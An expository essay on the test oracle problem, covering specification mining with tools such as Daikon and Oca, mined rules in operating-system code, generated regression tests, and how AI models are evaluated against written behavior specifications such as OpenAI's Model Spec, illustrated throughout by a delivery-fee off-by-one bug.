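# Specification mining and regression oracles: when a system's existing behavior becomes the standard it is judged by

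## Judging a system's output without a full specification

Specification mining and regression testing are two ways to check a program that has no complete written specification. Specification mining infers rules of expected behavior from a program's runs or its source code. Regression testing compares a new version with an older one and treats a difference as a possible fault. Both take their standard of correctness from the system being tested or an earlier version of it. People who evaluate AI models do much the same when they compare a model with its predecessor, and so do regulators who clear a new product because it resembles an old one.

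A computer can run a program on a million inputs overnight, but something must then decide whether each output is correct. Engineers call whatever makes this decision a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the problem as a bottleneck because nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had not helped with checking the outputs. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) defines an oracle as something that predicts the expected outcome and compares it with the actual one. The comparison is usually simple, but the prediction can be impossible, most clearly when the program was written to find an answer nobody knew.

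The obvious source for the expected outcome is a specification, which states what a system should do. The system's actual behavior must be able to violate the specification, because a description that changes whenever the program changes can never show that the program is wrong.

### The delivery fee

Take a web shop that charges 5 for delivery. The owners want delivery to be free from an order value of 50 upward. The programmer typed "greater than" where the rule needed "greater than or equal to". For an order of value v, the intention and the code are:

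- intended fee: 0 if v ≥ 50, otherwise 5
- fee in the code: 0 if v > 50, otherwise 5

The two agree on every order except one of exactly 50, where the customer should pay nothing and pays 5.

Whether a test catches a wrong output depends on its oracle, the means of judging whether the output is correct. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups: 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived oracles, 76 on implicit oracles, and 56 on what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output.

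A specified oracle checks the output against a formal specification. If the owners' rule is written as one, a test at 50 fails immediately. Often no formal specification exists, and Barr and colleagues add that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all". A specification can also be wrong. DAISTS, an early system, ran equations about a program alongside the program itself. When the two disagreed, somebody had to find out whether the mistake was in the code or in the equation.

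An implicit oracle checks for behavior that is wrong in nearly all software, such as a crash, so testers can use it without knowing what the program is for. The shop's code returns an ordinary number at 50 and does not crash, so an implicit oracle would not flag it.

A human tester may do better, because people bring expectations and norms that nobody has formalized. Barr and colleagues regard the human as the final source of oracle information when other sources are inadequate. But people are slow and expensive, and a tester who has never spoken to the owners might see nothing odd in "order 50, fee 5".

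The remaining kind is the derived oracle, which Barr and colleagues define broadly as one that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior using information from artefacts such as documentation and system executions, from properties of the system under test, or from other versions of it. Under this definition, an oracle can be derived from a manual, from a second program that another team has written independently (which they call a pseudo-oracle), or from a metamorphic relation, a rule that relates the outputs of several runs. For example, a program that computes eˣ should return values for a and −a whose product is 1, whatever the individual values are.

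In the shop example, a manual that promises free delivery "from 50" would expose the fault. A second program would too, unless its programmer made the same mistake. One natural metamorphic relation, that a larger order should never cost more to deliver, would miss it. The fees at 49, 50 and 51 are 5, 5 and 0, which satisfy the relation even though the fee at 50 should be 0.

Manuals and independent programs provide knowledge from outside the system. In the narrower and more exact sense, a derived oracle is a test oracle built without them, from the system's own behavior, code or earlier versions instead of from a specification. Daikon, a tool that reports properties that held in every observed run, supplies such oracles, as do programs that generate regression tests automatically.

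Suppose such a generator runs the shop's code on an order of 50 and stores a test with the resulting fee, 5, as the expected value. The test passes while the fault remains. Months later, a programmer notices the fault and corrects the condition, so the fee at 50 drops to 0. The test now fails, and a programmer in a hurry who trusts it will put the fault back.

### Sameness and correctness

The stored test is a regression oracle, a derived oracle that passes a new version if it behaves like an earlier one, called the reference version. The new output may match the old one or differ from it, and in either case it may be correct or incorrect. The shop example can illustrate all four combinations.

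| Order value | Fee in reference version | Fee in new version | Intended fee | Combination | Regression oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same, correct | passes, rightly |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | same, incorrect | passes a shared fault |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | different, correct | raises an alarm at a correction |
| 60 | 0 | 5 | 0 | different, incorrect | raises an alarm, rightly |

The oracle's verdict depends only on the fees in the reference and new versions, not on the intended fee. It therefore misses faults that both versions share and raises a false alarm when someone fixes a fault.

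Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness in a way that fits these errors. They compare a real oracle D with a "ground truth" oracle G that always gives the right answer, which nobody can have except for the most trivial programs. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a), for any test a), so an oracle that passes a shared fault is unsound. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)), so an oracle that raises an alarm at a correction is incomplete.

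For an input x, r(x) is the reference version's output, n(x) is the new version's, and c(x) is the correct one, assuming for now that there is only one. The regression oracle accepts the new output when n(x) = r(x), and that output is correct when n(x) = c(x). If r(x) = c(x), these conditions are the same and the oracle cannot err. If r(x) ≠ c(x), the oracle accepts the old wrong answer and rejects the correct one, and it is right only when it rejects a new wrong answer. Comparing n(x) with r(x) cannot by itself establish whether r(x) = c(x).

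So agreement with a reference version is evidence of correctness only if somebody has independent reason to trust that version on the behavior in question. Ten years of satisfied customers give the shop good reason to trust its code for orders of 20 and 80, but much less reason to trust it at exactly 50, where few orders fall and a customer who pays 5 too much may never complain. If an accountant has checked invoices of exactly 50 against the owners' policy and found them correct, the shop has good reason to trust the code there too.

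How much the comparison adds to existing trust depends on how the new version was written. If the two outputs agree, the new one is correct exactly when the old one is. Say the reference version has a 90 percent chance of being right about the fee at 50. If the new version copies the relevant line of code, the two will agree whether or not the fee is right, so the chance stays at 90 percent. Suppose instead that another programmer writes the new version from the owners' policy, also with a 90 percent chance of getting the fee right, and that the two programmers' mistakes are independent. With only two possible fees, both versions are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so agreement raises the chance that the fee is right to 81/82, or nearly 99 percent. The figures are invented, but agreement generally adds much less evidence when one program is derived from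 the other than when the two are written independently.

The literature does not always distinguish between comparing a system with an independent implementation and comparing it with its own earlier version. Patel and Hierons use "reference implementation" for any system that performs some of the same functions as the one under test. They treat a proposal to compare the execution records of an original program and its modified version as a variant of N-version testing, which checks several implementations against each other. The procedure is a variant, but agreement between the two versions is much weaker evidence of correctness because the modified version inherits most of its possible mistakes from the original.

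Regression testing checks whether a modification has disrupted something that used to work. Barr and colleagues note that it rests on an implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing functionality. This assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail when requirements change. If the shop's owners raise the threshold from 50 to 60, the right fee for an order of 55 changes from 0 to 5, and a stored test that was correct when it was recorded now fails on correct behavior. Barr and colleagues distinguish changed requirements like this one, which force engineers to overrule part of the old oracle, from added features, for which engineers can extend it.

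### Language models and their written standards

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. Its behavior comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, first using a large amount of existing text and then using examples and ratings of good responses. Because developers don't write this behavior line by line, when a model gives bad advice there is no coding error, such as a misplaced "greater than" sign, for a programmer to find and correct.

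New versions of these models replace old ones quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 and that existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The monitoring compared the new version with what came before, so it acted as a kind of regression oracle, and it may well have caught a real fault. Other releases change behavior on purpose. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 in its chat product on 29 October 2026 to give shorter and less flattering answers. A test that required the earlier answers would fail that update, just as the stored fee test fails the corrected shop.

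Language models also violate the assumption that each input has a single correct output. A request for advice on a difficult letter has many good answers, and two versions of a model can give different ones. The regression oracle then raises false alarms even when the reference version was right. Evaluators can check for similar behavior instead of identical wording, but they then need a standard for deciding which differences matter.

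Nobody has a complete specification of good conduct to judge a system against, and lack of effort is not the only reason. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, because success there has an objective criterion. Being "helpful and safe" depends instead on context and on value judgments about which people disagree, and intelligence alone does not determine the trade-offs. A written text also cannot anticipate every case, which is why a country with a constitution still needs courts. Another difficulty is deciding who has the authority to write the specification. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. They largely agreed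 with the company's existing text, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It counts as a specification because a model can violate it. In one of its published examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model complies with the spec if it provides the plan, and violates it if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The core of the document is a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by their source so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (rules that nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline (weak defaults). OpenAI put them in this order in September 2025.

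The current version dates from 29 October 2026. It is organized around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it does not mean literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which the model, when comparing job offers, may draw on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Where its understanding of what people want is incomplete, the model should use judgment, and an evaluator will also need judgment to check the result.

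Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function, which may return no verdict for some inputs, and the Model Spec fits that description well. It settles the tobacco case, but the five values often conflict, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. His main new criticism is that several principles would already give the answers to many of the added examples, so the examples do little to help an evaluator with difficult cases.

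Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution, and Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* names both as major examples of their kind. Each sets out in ordinary language the values and principles that the developer wants its model to follow. On thezvi's reading, the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution stresses character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened the contrast if anything. The difference probably matters for testing, because an evaluator can check a single response against a rule of action, but a trait of character shows itself over many responses. To judge any one of them, the evaluator has to ask what a person of good character would have done, so the test again relies on a human oracle, now guided by a text.

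*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of test scenarios that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. The suite tries to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Its scores need careful interpretation because OpenAI says they partly reflect measuring older models against newer policies. An older model can lose marks for violating a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

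The standard also depends partly on the models' behavior. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Model Spec is in many ways a description as well as a target, and that the text usually aims zero to three months ahead of present behavior. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the document, the company treats this as a serious bug and works to change either the behavior or the document. There can be good reasons to change the document, as there were when the survey respondents disagreed with it. But a specification that its owner may revise to match the system gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed one, so outsiders need the public record of revisions to see whether the document or the behavior was changed. OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

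Where the specification doesn't settle a case, evaluators still have the model's own outputs and those of the previous model. Some researchers try to infer a model's goals from its outputs. Both sets of outputs are easy to collect, and any standard built from them alone is a derived oracle.

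## Specifications mined from running programs and existing code

Specification miners infer rules that can look much like a written specification, such as that a number is never negative or that a program always closes the files it opens. Engineers use these rules as documentation and as checks on the next version. The basic difficulty, which Denmat, Gotlieb and Ducassé (2005) mention in passing in *Proving or Disproving Likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning*, is that rules inferred from an existing program describe its actual behavior, not its intended behavior. Mining can still find faults, mainly where a system behaves inconsistently, because one part can then count as evidence against another.

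### From program runs to likely invariants

The best-known specification miner is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues have developed since the late 1990s. An invariant is a property that holds at a certain point in a program on every execution. Daikon observes only some executions, so it reports likely invariants, which are properties that held in every observed run and are therefore probably always true. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure. The shop's delivery-fee code, which wrongly charges 5 on an order of exactly 50, is short enough that we can apply the procedure to it by hand.

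First, Daikon instruments the program by adding instructions at the start and end of each procedure to record the values of variables as the program runs. The fee procedure takes an order value v and returns a fee, so every run leaves a record of both.

Someone has to supply the runs, so suppose the shop's test suite places several hundred orders in whole units from 10 to 120, including some of 49, 50 and 51. The record then contains pairs such as (49, 5), (50, 5), (51, 0) and (120, 0).

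Daikon next generates candidate properties by putting variables into templates. The 2007 version had 75 templates, including "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x is at most y" and "this list is sorted". It can also make a property conditional, for example on which return statement the procedure reached. For the shop, the candidates would include "the fee is always 5", "v is at most the fee" and "the fee is never negative".

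In its simplest form, the algorithm starts with all the candidates, tests each one against the recorded samples, and discards it if any sample contradicts it. An order of 120 with a fee of 0 eliminates "the fee is always 5", and an order of 10 with a fee of 5 eliminates "v is at most the fee". Daikon skips candidates that follow from others (if x is always 5, it doesn't need to check whether x is odd). Ernst and colleagues report that such shortcuts reduce the number of checks by 99 percent.

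A statistical filter then removes patterns that rest on too few observations. Daikon computes the probability that a property would appear by chance in random input and reports the property only if this probability is below a limit chosen by the user. For example, a variable might be able to hold any integer from −5 to 5 but never be zero in the observed runs. If all eleven values are equally likely, three observations will miss zero with probability (10/11)³, or about 75 percent, so the absence of zero is very weak evidence. A hundred observations will miss it with probability (10/11)¹⁰⁰, which is below 0.01 percent, so the property "never zero" passes the filter.

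Daikon reports whatever survives. For the shop, the survivors would include these:

| Reported property | Where it comes from | If the tests become more varied | If someone corrects the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is 0 or 5 (and so never negative) | the owners' policy | stays | still holds |
| v is at most 120 | the tester's choice of orders | disappears | makes no difference |
| The fee is 5 exactly when v is at most 50 | the programmer's mistake | stays | an order of 50 violates it |

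Daikon's output lists all three in the same format, and all of them held in every run, so nothing in it distinguishes them. The statistical filter doesn't help much with the second one, because its calculation treats the inputs as random and a tester's orders usually aren't. If the tester never thought to go above 120, another thousand orders below 120 will make the bound look better supported without making it more likely to be correct.

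Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that a specification inferred from runs reveals information about the program's goal, but also about the particular implementation and the inputs it received. Their example is a stack, a data structure from which a program removes the most recently added item first. Daikon reported that the items on the stack were never null (the programming term for an empty reference), which was true only because the test suite never put a null on the stack. They still think the property is worth reporting because it exposes a gap in the tests, just as "x < 10" can mean that nobody tried a large value. This defense is fair if the reader recognizes that the property is an accident of the tests.

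Software can do part of the recognizing. Denmat and colleagues ran Daikon on a small function that takes two whole numbers, n and r, and returns r + 1 if n is positive and odd, and r otherwise. Their 25 test cases exercised every branch of the code. Daikon reported three likely invariants:

- if r is 0, the result is 0
- if the result is 0, r was 0
- the result is at least r

The first property fails for n = 1 and r = 0, and the second for n = 1 and r = −1, so two of the three held in the tests only by chance, even though the tests had covered all branches. Denmat and colleagues translated the program into a system of constraints and asked a solver for an execution that violates the property. Finding such a counterexample disproves the property, and establishing that none exists proves it. The solver may also run on without an answer, which leaves the property undecided. In the example, it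 disproved the first two properties and proved the third.

On the shop's code, the same method would immediately refute "v is at most 120". It would also prove that the fee is 5 exactly when v is at most 50, since this is true of the code. Stronger verification therefore makes the faulty rule look better supported. The same problem applies to a result from Nimmer and Ernst (2002), who found that even small test suites let Daikon capture nearly all the behavior that a static checker (a tool that analyzes code without running it) needed for its proofs. The checker then guaranteed that the implementations satisfied the generated specifications and were free of runtime exceptions. Freedom from runtime exceptions is useful whatever the program is for, but a proof that the program satisfies specifications generated from its own behavior only confirms what the program does.

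This can be exactly what a programmer needs when changing unfamiliar code, because the rest of the program may depend on properties that nobody planned. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) reported that Daikon rediscovered the known invariants of textbook programs and found others that helped in modifying a C program that had no stated invariants. As a test oracle, though, the mined list is a regression oracle written in general terms, and it raises the same false alarm when someone corrects the fee.

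### Sorting the list by hand

Removing the third line requires knowing the owners' policy, and removing the second requires understanding the code well enough to imagine an order of 121. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues tested how well people do the second task.

Staats and colleagues worked with 11 graduate students at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University (KNU). Each student received one of three small Java classes: a stack, a matrix or a polynomial function. The stack had only 35 statements. The researchers ran Daikon on 1,000 random tests per class, a number they chose so that incorrect invariants would be fairly common without dominating. Between 65 and 83 percent of the resulting invariants were correct.

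To establish which ones were correct, they looked for counterexamples. They ran 100,000 more random tests, then ran a second random tester for 24 hours, and three of the authors examined the remaining ones by hand. They accepted as correct any they couldn't falsify.

Working on paper, the students spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five invariants of their own to get to know the code. They then marked each of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect, but could leave some undecided. The average share they misclassified varied by class and university, from 9.1 to 31.7 percent of the correct invariants and from 26.1 to 58.6 percent of the incorrect ones.

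The KNU students who had the stack did worst on incorrect invariants. Of the stack's 85 invariants, 55 were correct and 30 were not. At the average rates, a student would keep about 41 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones, so 30 percent of the sorted list would still be wrong, compared with 35 percent before sorting. By the same arithmetic, the KAIST students with the matrix cut the incorrect share from 18 percent to about 7, but they also discarded nearly a quarter of the correct invariants.

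Staats and colleagues had expected people to overlook counterexamples, but not to reject so many true properties, and they could not find out why. None of program size, grades, years of experience or the complexity of the invariant explained the results. Some invariants were harder than others, and the students who got the hard ones right tended to do well overall, so the errors weren't just noise.

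Professionals would probably do better, since the participants were students who had never seen the code before. The KNU group also had only 35 minutes for 84 to 88 invariants, or about 25 seconds each. Nimmer and Ernst had concluded from an earlier study of 33 users that removing incorrect invariants was usually easy, but Staats and colleagues point out that those users had a static checker to help them, which testers often lack.

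The more important limitation, which points the other way, is that the experiment measures how well people spot accidents of the test inputs, not how well they spot faults. Staats and colleagues told the students that the purpose was regression testing and that they could take the program to be correct. In their words, "the program should do what it already does". Under that instruction, "the fee is 5 exactly when v is at most 50" counts as a correct invariant, and a student who called it incorrect would lose a mark. To spot faults, students would also need to know what the program is supposed to do, and I see no reason in the results to expect spotting faults to be easier.

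Daikon's output also needs much more sorting on code from working projects. For *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019), Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues sampled 35 methods from seven C# projects and had experienced programmers judge the nearly 500 pre- and postconditions that Daikon inferred for them. The programmers judged 30 percent valid, 40 percent incorrect and 30 percent irrelevant to the method. One method adds a number to a counter, and Daikon inferred that the counter is always zero beforehand. The test suite called the method many times, but never twice on the same counter. For another method, Daikon inferred that every element of a list must be "Name" or "ToString", presumably because the tests used no other values.

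Hellendoorn and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from source code which invariants are valid. For training data, they ran a hundred random samples of each project's tests, each containing a tenth of the tests, and labeled an invariant valid if it held in every run that reached the method. This teaches the network to recognize invariants that hold only by chance in a small sample, but an invariant that describes a fault is still labeled valid if the fault shows up in every sample.

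### Rules taken from what most code does

Daikon discards a property at the first counterexample, so it cannot report a pattern that holds 999 times and fails once, even though in a large program that one failure may be the most interesting event in the trace.

A tool can detect such departures by mining a rule from earlier runs and watching for later runs that break it. DIDUCE, a tool for Java programs that Ernst and colleagues describe, prints a message whenever a variable takes a value outside its previous pattern. It helped explain several known errors and revealed two new ones. In the shop, suppose the earlier runs included orders of 49 and 51 but none of 50. The mined rules would be a fee of 5 for orders up to 49 and a fee of 0 for orders from 51. The first order of 50 then raises an alarm, and the programmer who investigates may discover the fault. But the corrected code would also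 have raised an alarm, because a fee of 0 at 50 is just as new. The alarm therefore shows the programmer where to look, but not whether the code there is wrong.

Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining specifications* (2002), used statistical learning to infer protocols, the rules about the order in which a program must call the functions of an interface. For instance, a program should open a file, read from it any number of times, and then close it. They assumed that a working program has been debugged well enough that its behavior strongly hints at the correct protocol. Their miner records a program's calls and the data that pass between them, then cuts the record into short scenarios of related calls. From these it learns a probabilistic automaton, a diagram of states in which each transition has a frequency. It then removes the transitions that the scenarios rarely use, and the remaining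 diagram is the proposed protocol.

The last step makes it possible for the miner to find errors in the program it learned from. If only a few scenarios read from a file after closing it, the step removes that transition, and those scenarios then violate the protocol. But it also removes rare sequences that are legitimate. And if most of the program fails to close its files, closing will be optional in the learned protocol.

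The most persuasive case for mining comes from a study of source code rather than program runs. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues set out to find errors in an operating system without knowing what was correct. They compared this to cross-examining witnesses in court, where if two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, even if nobody knows which. Here, the statements are beliefs that the code implies its programmer held.

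Engler and colleagues call a belief a MUST belief if the code leaves no doubt that the programmer holds it. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a program that follows a null pointer will typically crash. So a programmer who wants safe code and follows a pointer must believe that it isn't null. One Linux kernel driver tested whether a pointer called "card" was null and, if it was, followed it to print an error message. Another driver followed a pointer and tested three lines later whether it was null. Either the test is unnecessary or the earlier line is dangerous, and in both cases a programmer should look at the code.

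Finding these contradictions requires neither a majority nor a specification of what the driver is for. It does require a small piece of outside knowledge, that following a null pointer is bad in any program. An implicit oracle uses the same kind of standard.

A MAY belief could instead be a coincidence. Suppose the code often holds a certain lock when it uses a certain variable. (A lock stops two parts of a program from changing shared data at the same time.) The programmer may believe that the lock protects the variable, or the variable may happen to appear in code that holds the lock for another reason. Engler and colleagues provisionally treat every such belief as a rule and count how often the code follows it. In their example, the code uses variable a four times, three of them with the lock held, and variable b three times, only once with the lock held. The unprotected use of a is a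 better candidate for a bug than either unprotected use of b.

They rank the candidates with the z statistic for a proportion. If the code obeys a rule in e of n places, and p₀ is the proportion to compare it with, then

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With p₀ set at 0.9, z is −1 for a, which is protected in three of its four uses, and about −3.3 for b, which is protected in one of three. A rule that holds in 99 places out of 100 scores 3, and one that holds in 999 out of 1,000 scores about 10.4. The highest scores go to rules that hold almost every time across many cases, so the rare exceptions to those rules come first in the list. A programmer reads down the list and stops when coincidences begin to outnumber bugs.

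Engler and colleagues built six checkers on these ideas and found hundreds of bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. Many of their reports led to kernel patches. The checkers also derived all the rules that the group had previously specified by hand, and ten to one hundred times more. This is strong evidence against the charge that mining only ratifies existing behavior, because the checkers took their rules only from the code and still found bugs in it that testing and inspection had missed.

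The reply works only where the code is inconsistent. Suppose the shop computes the delivery fee in twenty places, such as the basket page, the invoice and the phone app. If nineteen use the correct condition and one uses "greater than", a miner that looks for deviations will flag the faulty one. If all twenty use "greater than", it will find nothing to flag. And if nineteen are wrong because a programmer copied the original mistake, and the twentieth is right because its author read the owners' policy, the miner will report the correct one as a probable bug.

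Copying also weakens the analogy with witnesses. Engler and colleagues argue that when thousands of people do the same thing, the majority is probably right, which is reasonable if those people decided separately. A thousand copies of one driver's error-handling code are closer to one witness's statement repeated a thousand times, but the z statistic counts them as a thousand separate witnesses.

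*Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (Deutschbein, 2021) describes the Memory Sinkhole, a vulnerability that entered x86 processors in the mid-1990s with a new operating mode and remained exploitable until a 2011 release. Researchers first demonstrated it publicly in 2015. Manufacturers had tested these processors for security, but not against a specification that ruled out this attack. Comparing a new processor with its predecessor would not have exposed the vulnerability, because both had it.

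Deutschbein's miner nevertheless used records of operating systems running on the design to produce properties that would have blocked the attack if the processors had enforced them. This may be because ordinary software never does the unusual things the attack requires, so the miner inferred rules against them. For the shop, "no order exceeds 120" is a useless accident, but in security a rule that forbids whatever normal use never does can be a good defense. Somebody still has to choose which rules to enforce because, as Deutschbein notes, miners do not by themselves distinguish security from ordinary function. In this case, the known attack showed which properties mattered.

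### Properties proposed by language models

A miner can only produce specifications that fit its templates. Daikon's templates cannot call a project's own functions, which rules out most of what programmers would say about their code. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models instead of templates to propose candidate specifications. These models can draw on function names, comments and documentation, which often hint at what the code was intended to do.

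*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) presents a specification miner called Oca. A language model proposes up to five properties for the entry and exit of each method, based on the method's code and the documentation of its class. Oca inserts these properties into the program as checks, runs the project's tests, and discards any property that a run falsifies. On average, 28 percent of the surviving properties called one of the project's own methods.

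Arvan and colleagues compared the validity of 50 surviving properties from Oca and 50 from Daikon, all drawn from six large Java projects. Two of the researchers judged each property without knowing which tool had produced it, and the third settled disagreements. They counted a property as valid if it followed from the program's semantics and the programmer's expressed intent, and as a false positive if it had survived only because no test contradicted it. The false-positive rate was 18 percent for Oca and 76 percent for Daikon. The sample is small and covers only 19 methods, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

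The 76 percent is much worse than the figures from 2012, when at most 35 percent of Daikon's invariants were incorrect, but roughly in line with the 70 percent that Hellendoorn and colleagues found incorrect or irrelevant. The difference probably comes more from the programs and the judges than from Daikon. Staats and colleagues used small, self-contained classes with a thousand random tests each and asked whether a property was true of the code. The later studies used methods from large projects, where the existing tests cover a small part of the possible behavior, and their judges also considered what the code was for. A validity rate for mined properties is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the programs were tested and what the judges counted as valid.

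Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the properties find bugs. They took 25 known bugs from five Java projects, removed the tests that reveal them, and mined properties by running the remaining tests on the faulty versions. Then they ran the removed tests. A bug counted as exposed if these tests violated a mined property that held in every test of the corrected version. Oca exposed nine of the 25 bugs and Daikon four. Five of Oca's nine came from a single project, and Daikon did better on another, so the size of Oca's advantage is uncertain.

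A property mined from faulty code can still be right, as one of these bugs shows. A statistics method returns a sum of squared errors, which cannot be negative. Because of rounding, the faulty version returned about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ for one input, although the documented result in such cases was zero. None of the remaining tests used that input, so both tools inferred that the result is never negative, and the bug-revealing test then violated that property.

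It matters whether the tests that reveal a bug run before or after a property is mined. Suppose a language model reads a comment in the shop's code, "free delivery from 50", and proposes that the fee is 0 whenever v is at least 50. If no test places an order of exactly 50, the property survives, and the first such order exposes the fault. But if a test already places that order, the code returns 5 and the miner discards the correct property as false. The experiment reasonably left out the revealing tests during mining, because a developer who hasn't discovered a bug usually has no test for it. However, it then supplied those tests and used the corrected version of the code to confirm that the violated property was right. In practice, a developer has to find the revealing input and decide whether the code or the property is wrong.

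Many systems also check the model's proposals by proof. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, summarize the usual procedure as guess, verify and refine. A language model guesses a set of specifications for a program, and a verification tool tries to prove them along with a target property. If the proof fails, the system either deletes the specifications that the tool's feedback marks as wrong or prompts the model to rewrite them, and tries again. Chen and colleagues compared four styles of specification across six models and found that deletion was more efficient, while rewriting corrected more and kept richer specifications.

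"Erroneous" in this procedure means that the tool could not prove the statement for the program as it stands. With the shop's code, the verifier would reject "the fee is 0 whenever v is at least 50" but accept a rewrite that replaced "at least" with "more than". The refinement would turn a correct specification into a description of the fault. If a person has supplied the target property, that property can still express what the program is meant to do, and the generated specifications only have to help prove it. Without such a target, the generated specifications are checked only against the code.

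An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a specification mined from code depends on that code. A short C function adds up the decimal digits of a number, and its specification defines the digit sum recursively: take the last digit, then add the digit sum of the rest. The function's loop does the same thing step by step. Proving that the two agree is a real achievement and would catch a mistake in the loop, but the same proof would go through if the customer had wanted the sum of the squares of the digits. Chen and colleagues also observed that the more capable models sometimes avoid complex logical expressions, apparently to be sure of getting the specification right, which favors safe statements over informative ones.

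Other work that Arvan and colleagues review differs mainly in what it takes as the standard. Pei and colleagues trained a model to predict Daikon's invariants from source code. It reached 86 percent precision and recall, but this was measured against Daikon's own output, so a high score means that the model reproduces Daikon's results closely, including invariants that hold only by accident. Balestra and colleagues (2026) had a language model write additional tests to falsify inferred assertions, which removed up to 12 percent of the invalid ones. Endres and colleagues (2024) took the standard from outside the code by asking language models to turn a method's written documentation into postconditions. These would have detected only 64 of 525 known bugs (about 12 percent), but they can contradict the code even where it is consistent, as when all twenty copies of the shop's fee rule are wrong.

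*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a project on certifying aircraft software that keeps the system's intended behavior separate from properties learned from running it. The project team came from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, and included Ernst. They draw on an approach to safety assessment that asks first whether the developers have captured the system's intent accurately, then whether the design is correct with respect to that intent, and finally whether anything the system does beyond it is harmless. Their case study was a module that helps a small drone recover from failures such as a low battery or a lost GPS signal. They wrote its requirements in a structured language and derived the test oracles from those requirements. They also used Daikon, but treated the properties it learned as "putative".

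## Tests generated from the code they are meant to check

Daikon generalizes from a program's runs. A test generator just picks an input, runs the code on it, and stores the output as the expected value of a test. The shop's stored test, which requires a fee of 5 on an order of 50, was generated this way. Until recently, specialized tools wrote most of these tests, but developers now also ask language models to write them.

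### From an input to an assertion

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, such as a single procedure. It starts with a test prefix, which sets up data and calls the code. It ends with an assertion, called the test's oracle, which compares the result with an expected value and makes the test fail if they differ.

Randoop and EvoSuite, two well-known test generators for Java, find their inputs in different ways. Randoop builds test prefixes at random, one call at a time, according to its manual (Randoop, 2024). It selects a procedure and takes the arguments from values that earlier tests have computed. It then runs the sequence, discards it if it is invalid, and otherwise writes an assertion from whatever the code returned. In the manual's example, the sequence creates an empty set and checks whether it contains 100. The code returns "false", so Randoop asserts that the result is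 "false". That is the right answer, but Randoop would also have asserted "true" if a fault had made the code return it.

EvoSuite uses an evolutionary search. It starts with random tests, varies and recombines them, and keeps those that execute more of the code's branches. Like Randoop, it derives its assertions from the code's current behavior.

Sometimes the result worth checking is stored inside an object, and no call returns it directly. *Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* describes a technique for this case, in which the user names observer methods that report on an object's state. In its example, a test adds a connection between two nodes of a network and calls an observer that returns a node's number of connections. The returned number becomes the expected value in an assertion. The test checks only what the observers report, so it won't fail when other behavior changes,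 whether the change is a bug or a fix.

Randoop also has an implicit oracle, which doesn't come from the code under test. It checks a few contracts that every Java object should satisfy, such as that an object is equal to itself. With this check, Randoop found that the library in OpenJDK, a widely used implementation of Java, could build a set that was not equal to itself. Randoop writes the tests that violate a contract to a separate file from the regression tests. When it finishes, every test in the error file fails and every test in the regression file passes. But no general contract covers delivery fees, so a test that records the shop's fault would go in the regression file.

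Exceptions are harder to classify. An exception is a signal that interrupts a program when something has gone wrong, and it may mean the code is faulty or the caller supplied a bad input. A binary search, for instance, works only on a sorted list and may reasonably throw an exception if it gets an unsorted one. Randoop has no information about such conditions, so by default it treats any exception as the correct response to the input. This avoids many false alarms, but a regression test can then require an exception that the code should not throw.

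### Tests of real faults

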